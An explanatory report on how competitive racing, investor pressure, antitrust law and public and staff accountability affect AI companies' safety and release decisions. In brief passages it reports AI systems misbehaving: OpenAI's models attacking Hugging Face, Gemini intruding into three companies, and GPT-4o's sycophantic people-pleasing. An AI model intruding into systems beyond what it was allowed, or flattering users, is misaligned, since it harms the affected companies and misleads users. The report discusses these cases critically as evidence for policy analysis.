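How much safety a company gives up may also depend on how many rivals it has and what it knows about them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win.

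The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know:

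- If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
- If everyone knows every capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e.

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, a leader that knew its position would accept a 70% chance of disaster.

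The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, which means that natural differences between teams can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
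| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely here when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know where they stand in the race. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to expect that a small cut will decide the race.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 4 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

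American frontier companies resemble the dangerous case in how close they are to one another. Amodei wrote in November that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Public benchmarks, and the perplexity figures that OpenAI has begun to publish, help each company see how close its rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing such figures without a binding rule could increase the danger. But a regulator needs some measure of capability to enforce a rule, and they acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

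The percentages are not forecasts for AI companies, because the model covers a single race with one winner, while real companies sell a series of AI systems and can become more careful after an accident.

### Haste in structural biology

Scientists who compete to publish first also have to choose between speed and care, and their work is easier to measure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Spending longer on a structure can make it more accurate, but another team may publish it first. Hill and Stein predicted that the most promising proteins would attract the most competitors and that biologists would therefore rush work on them.

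They tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality. They estimated a protein's promise by predicting how often others would cite its structure, using facts that biologists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Biologists finished the structures of the more promising proteins more than two months sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

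Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, because promising proteins might be harder to solve, and found little change. Promise and quality were less strongly related in the work of structural genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job is to fill gaps in the archive and who care less about publishing first. This suggests that competition caused much of the decline. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and make fewer quality checks.

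The main harm was wasted work, because later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at about $120,000 each, have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion with a wider range of prices.

A company that improves a rushed AI model later cannot undo a cyberattack the model has already carried out. Haste could therefore do far more harm in AI than in biology, even if competition reduced the quality of testing by the same amount. The study also suggests that companies would most rush their most valuable models, which may also be the most dangerous.

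### Promises that depend on rivals

The evidence that AI companies hurry their testing is weaker. The Decoder noted press reports of shorter safety reviews at OpenAI, but the time for outside tests has not fallen steadily. Companies rarely explain why a test was short, and a rival's launch is only one possible reason.

Competition has had a clearer effect on the companies' written promises. Rodriguez sums up the competitor clause in OpenAI's safety framework as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The clause resembles the repeated-game strategy of holding only while the other company does. It protects OpenAI from losing customers to a careless rival, and it might deter a rival that wanted OpenAI to stay careful. But it also lets the least careful company lower OpenAI's standards. OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor's safeguards were comparable to its own,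 yet in September it did not know how careful its rivals were.

Anthropic's promises have changed in a similar way. By June 2026, four months after dropping its pledge to pause, it expected to slow down or pause only if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It reasoned that pausing alone would only change which company was in front. Tech Trenches called this position "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

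A company that holds back alone could also fall further behind as AI does more of the research. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a rival's AI could do all of its research, she argues, a company that paused for a month might fall several months behind.

### Holds that cost the company something

Companies sometimes wait even when it hurts them. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted by Tech Trenches. In November he called Anthropic's hold on general releases and its six-week training delay "costly delays", according to Scripps News. OpenAI's pauses in August and September also took time from its most important work. The two-company game played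 once cannot explain these decisions, but concern about reputation, liability or the danger itself might.

Some of the delays in 2026 were imposed by the government and are not evidence of restraint by the companies. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the government had ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies also kept selling other models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concluded that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter had "arrived on schedule". That understates the significance of the Mythos hold, which kept a finished product off the market for months, but it is a fair description of the training delay, whose commercial cost will come later.

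Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and says those employers soon become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have the same effect. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

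His evidence about hiring comes from his own experience, but outsiders can check the case of the embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and OpenAI followed with its November agreements, though on weaker terms than Altman had promised.

The race to the top is more likely to spread testing methods and outside scrutiny than long delays. A company that admits outside evaluators may attract better staff and loses little time, so its rivals gain by doing the same. But when a company delays a model, its rivals may gain more by moving ahead than by waiting.

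### Google's autumn releases

Google had strong reasons to release a new model in the autumn of 2026. It had not released a flagship since the Gemini 3 series in November 2025, and investors were worried about the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI was still in its September pause and had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two days earlier.

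Google first gave Argon to trusted cybersecurity defenders, then released it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers in mid-October. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* described the wider release as an attempt to recover lost ground. Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Argon, un nou model AI* noted that Meta had announced its own new model, Muse Wonder Full, the day before the wider release. Argon's initial price per unit of text was a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that Argon matched Astra's score on one index of general ability at 60% of the cost per task.

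This sequence fits the two-company game, in which a company gains by releasing while its rival holds. It is equally consistent with Google having finished Argon on its own schedule and judged it safe. As precautions, Google took part in the government's voluntary testing programme and used the defenders' experience to improve its safeguards. But it had only about two weeks to learn from them before the wider release, which came less than a month after it disclosed Gemini's intrusions into three companies.

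OpenAI still had other models to sell, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point below Argon on the same index.

### Anthropic's prospectus and flotation

Investors can make it harder for a company to delay a release, even if no rival launches a model. On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Nearly a third of the 335 pages dealt with risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic warned that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also told investors that it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release and might get this wrong (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

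Anthropic disclosed the training delay and warned, among the risks in its prospectus, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. The warning shows that Anthropic considered the possible slowdown important enough to disclose. It does not prove that investors object to delays, because companies list many unlikely events in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

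Anthropic's contracts for computing power are a more concrete source of pressure. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that they total $475 billion over the next decade and that Anthropic cannot cancel most of them. Spread evenly, that is about $5.5 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can use the computers to serve existing customers during a hold, but its revenue depends on how much those customers use its models. If a delay drove them to a rival, Anthropic would still owe most of the money.

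Anthropic's cash reserves and voting structure reduce this pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to survive a long delay. Its founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. However, Zvi also reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. Amodei wants a law to slow this kind of automation, which gives shareholders a reason to hope the law does not pass.

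Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose about 7% eleven days later, when Amodei announced the six-week training delay. Tech Trenches took the rise as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but acknowledged that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Investors had also been able to read about the delay since October, so the price may already have reflected it.

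### Earnings targets and injuries at work

Older companies offer better evidence of how financial targets affect safety. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) combined company accounts with workplace injury records that the US government collected from 2002 to 2011. They focused on firms whose profits had just met or barely exceeded analysts' forecasts, because managers there had probably worked hard to avoid falling short. In one case they cite, eBay's share price fell 22% after its earnings came in a penny below expectations.

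These firms had about 12% more injuries relative to their size than other firms, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. UCLA Anderson Review gives a range of 5% to 15%. Injuries were higher where the firms had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee had produced more. An AI company could make similar savings by giving testers less computing power or asking the same staff to finish sooner.

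The study cannot prove that the targets caused the injuries, because firms that barely meet forecasts may differ from others in ways that do not appear in their accounts. But the explanation is more believable because the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and in firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to have taken more care when accidents had clear consequences for the firm. Liability for AI accidents or strict safety terms in government contracts might have a similar effect.

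Attention from the stock market can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms that more analysts followed, particularly where internal governance was weak. Managers at these firms were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The two findings are compatible, since an analyst can publish a forecast that tempts managers to cut corners and also ask them about accidents. Anthropic's flotation could therefore bring both more pressure to launch and more scrutiny, though analysts can count injuries far more easily than they can judge whether a model is misaligned.

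### Whether competition law blocks an agreed delay

Companies that fear waiting alone could agree to wait together, but the Sherman Act makes this risky in the United States. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in that category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public.

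The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead considers several versions of Alaga and Schuett's plan for pauses after failed evaluations. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk, because it has made no agreement. A formal contract between rivals carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The commitments and checks that make a pause credible to rivals also help prove in court that an agreement exists.

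In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had agreed to slow down when they publicly supported Amodei's first essay (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers did not object to any company slowing down on its own. Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, but Felstead notes that companies may avoid cooperating just to escape years of litigation and the threat of triple damages.

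Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies did not need one, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already holding such talks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was also skeptical, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

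These officials may be right about safety research, but that doesn't settle whether companies can legally agree to delay releases. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, none of which requires companies to agree on a launch date. Government guidance from 2014 makes it fairly safe to share technical details of cyberattacks, but Mondaq cautions that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the government withdrew its broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

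Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a joint slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law should permit one because preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. He told reporters they could have emphasised shared safety procedures and let slower releases follow from those, according to Clubic. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion after they agreed not to cut emissions further than the law required, so AI companies would be safer agreeing on a minimum amount of testing than on a maximum.

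Congress could remove most of the legal risk by requiring developers to stop at set capability levels, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

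## How public, political and staff pressure changes release decisions

An AI company has to justify its release decisions to investors, customers, employees, politicians and the press. Some of them want a model released sooner, while others want it held back. Their influence depends partly on whether they speak up before or after the company decides, because people who expect to explain a decision think differently from people who have already made it.

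### Answering to an audience

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's views or actions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces errors of judgement, increases them or has no effect. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People think more carefully if they respect their audience, do not know its views and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to shift their views towards it.

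Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this idea by asking 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty. They promised some participants anonymity and told the rest that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. They told some of this second group that the other person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and some nothing about the person's views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half did so afterwards.

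Two coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty was barbaric scored 1. Someone who also acknowledged the opposing view, but did not try to reconcile the two, scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
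| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People facing an audience whose views they didn't know thought in more complex ways, but only if they had not yet taken a position. Those who had already taken one mostly looked for reasons why they were right. Taking a position did not reduce complexity by itself, since anonymous participants scored about the same whether or not they had taken one. Among people who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, those expecting a liberal listener gave more liberal opinions than the anonymous participants, and those expecting a conservative listener gave more conservative ones.

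Complex thoughts are not necessarily correct, and even the best group's average was low. Managers may also behave differently from participants in a laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what their key constituencies would accept rather than the most accurate information.

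AI executives usually know what their audiences want. Investors hope for a launch, and after an accident much of the public wants caution. An outside evaluator is closer to the useful kind of audience if executives cannot predict its conclusions and have to face it before they settle on a date. Pressure from a known audience may also wear off. Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt an audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. This could be one reason the caution that follows an accident fades.

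### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Participants who were questioned thought results should not affect their ratings, even though they had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

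A bad result can be fair evidence against a decision if outsiders do not know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey give the example of space-shuttle accidents, and note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. The public knows much less about an AI company's tests than the company does, so it has reason to be suspicious after an accident. But if another company took the same gamble and was lucky, nobody will question its executives.

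A successful hold on a release is even harder to recognise, because a sound warning can look mistaken once people have acted on it. Tetlock and Mellers make this point about intelligence agencies in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, where they compare judging analysts by how carefully they reason with judging them by how often they are right. Careful procedure can turn into an empty ritual, while people judged only on results find ways to manipulate the score. Managers at the food company Heinz, for example, received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. A regulator could combine the two methods by reviewing a developer's safety argument before a release and later checking how many of its predictions came true.

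### How alarm feeds on itself

Public alarm about a risk can grow even when no new facts appear. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely if they can easily recall examples. After a striking event, some people express alarm. Others, who have little information of their own, reasonably treat that alarm as evidence, and still others repeat it to win approval or avoid criticism. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, which persuades more people.

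A simple example shows how little evidence a large consensus may rest on. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and people announce their opinions one after another. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three. If the first two people agree, the third should follow them even if her own evidence disagrees, because it is outweighed two to one. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process starts again. The probability that the agreement is mistaken is therefore

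(1/3)² / ((1/3)² + (2/3)²) = 1/5.

A hundred people could agree and still have a 20% chance of being wrong. If each had reported only their own evidence, the majority would almost certainly have been right. This kind of agreement can leave people wrongly reassured as easily as wrongly alarmed.

Activists and companies can both exploit this process. According to Kuran and Sunstein, environmental groups publicise apparent disasters to win tighter rules, while corporations publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Such campaigns often help by drawing attention to neglected problems. To limit the harm from mistaken campaigns, Kuran and Sunstein propose better protecting civil servants from sudden public demands and creating a public scientific database.

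The reaction to the Hugging Face incident partly fits this account. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk in September that people had heard of the incident in mid-August but it "wasn't huge yet". Concern grew as it merged with existing anger about data centres. The host, Jordan Schneider, said his mother had asked him whether to withdraw some money and hide it under a mattress. He thought the story spread because it resembled decades of films about rogue AI, and doubted that a chemical leak would have had the same effect.

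But people had also learned new facts. The investigations published in late August made the incident look much worse, and Sun said that journalists who had dismissed earlier warnings as speculation changed their minds because this attack had really happened. The fact that people became more alarmed is therefore not enough to show that they were wrong to be.

### The return of GPT-4o

Customers can press a company to keep a model available as well as to withdraw one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, with no deprecation period, according to Willison. Users complained, and the next day Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. OpenAI had done so by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally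 screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported that users had objected to GPT-5's colder personality.

OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users said they preferred it and wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

Altman reversed the decision within a day, although the experiment might lead us to expect him to defend it. One reason may be that OpenAI still had GPT-4o and could switch it back on. Tetlock expects people to defend themselves most when they have to answer for something they cannot change.

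The protesting users were not judging GPT-4o's safety, and they may even have been defending one of its faults. The model was known for its people-pleasing style, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted, and some users had grown attached to it. Less than four months before the protest, OpenAI had withdrawn a particularly sycophantic update of the same model.

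OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. A small but passionate group of users had delayed the retirement by six months.

### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately or hold back a model.

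In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. Because some signatories also make release decisions, the letter was only partly pressure from staff on their leaders.

The letter's careful wording helped attract signatures because people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary or that AI might kill everyone. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter played down the danger. Wording that allows hundreds more people to sign also gives executives less specific guidance about what to do.

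OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but its effect on their release decisions is uncertain. OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause three weeks later, but attributed the pause to the July incident and Astra. The letter may have influenced how the companies described their decisions. OpenAI put "pacing" in the title of the pause announcement, and Amodei put "pace the frontier" in the title of his September essay.

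### Resignation, inquiries and the president

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a public warning that AI could kill all humans. Sun said on ChinaTalk that Coxon's post had spread well beyond the usual audience for AI safety, and that the musicians Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were posting about it. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within about a week of the resignation. But the resignation probably wasn't what changed his mind, since he had called in June for the government to have the power to block releases and had signed the employees' letter in July.

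Congress and the Federal Trade Commission also opened inquiries into AI companies in 2026. Having to answer for a past accident they cannot undo may make executives more defensive. But they could make a better decision next time if they expect investigators to read their records later. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their holds to security problems and their models' behaviour, so the idea that the inquiries influenced them is a guess based on timing.

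President Trump refused to slow AI and called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI nevertheless shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same month. His administration's formal orders had a much clearer effect than his remarks. Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 within hours of receiving one in June.

Calling the campaign a conspiracy could still weaken later scrutiny. In a review quoted by Beck, Tetlock warned that people who consider an audience illegitimate may assert their own views more vigorously or stop engaging with the task. Executives who thought their critics were part of a plot might do the same.

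### What opinion polls can add

Rodriguez says that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. She does not give the poll's wording, sample size or date, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants from a particular release decision. Tetlock told Beck that poll results depend heavily on how pollsters phrase the question. Someone who says AI is moving too fast might want a ban on new models, slower construction of data centres or simply fewer changes to ChatGPT.

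Sun expected few voters to rank AI among their five most important issues or to have an opinion on embedded evaluators, but she thought they generally felt that the companies were reckless and needed regulation. Politicians could use that feeling to justify many different laws, and it hardly helps a company choose between a two-week hold and a staged release.

### Publicity and disclosure

Publicity about one company's accident may prompt others to look for accidents of their own. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which strongly suggests that the publicity prompted it.

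General publicity was not enough to make Google disclose its cases. It did so 59 days after OpenAI's announcement, in response to a newspaper's inquiry. These dates do not establish when Google learned of the intrusions or how long it kept them quiet.

Publicity can also give a company a reason to wait. Executives who expect the public to judge them by the result may want to finish the investigation and repair the damage before saying anything. Meanwhile, customers and other potential victims would have less chance to protect themselves. The reporting deadlines in California and New York reduce a company's freedom to wait. They apply whether or not a journalist has asked, but they work only if someone at the company notices the incident.
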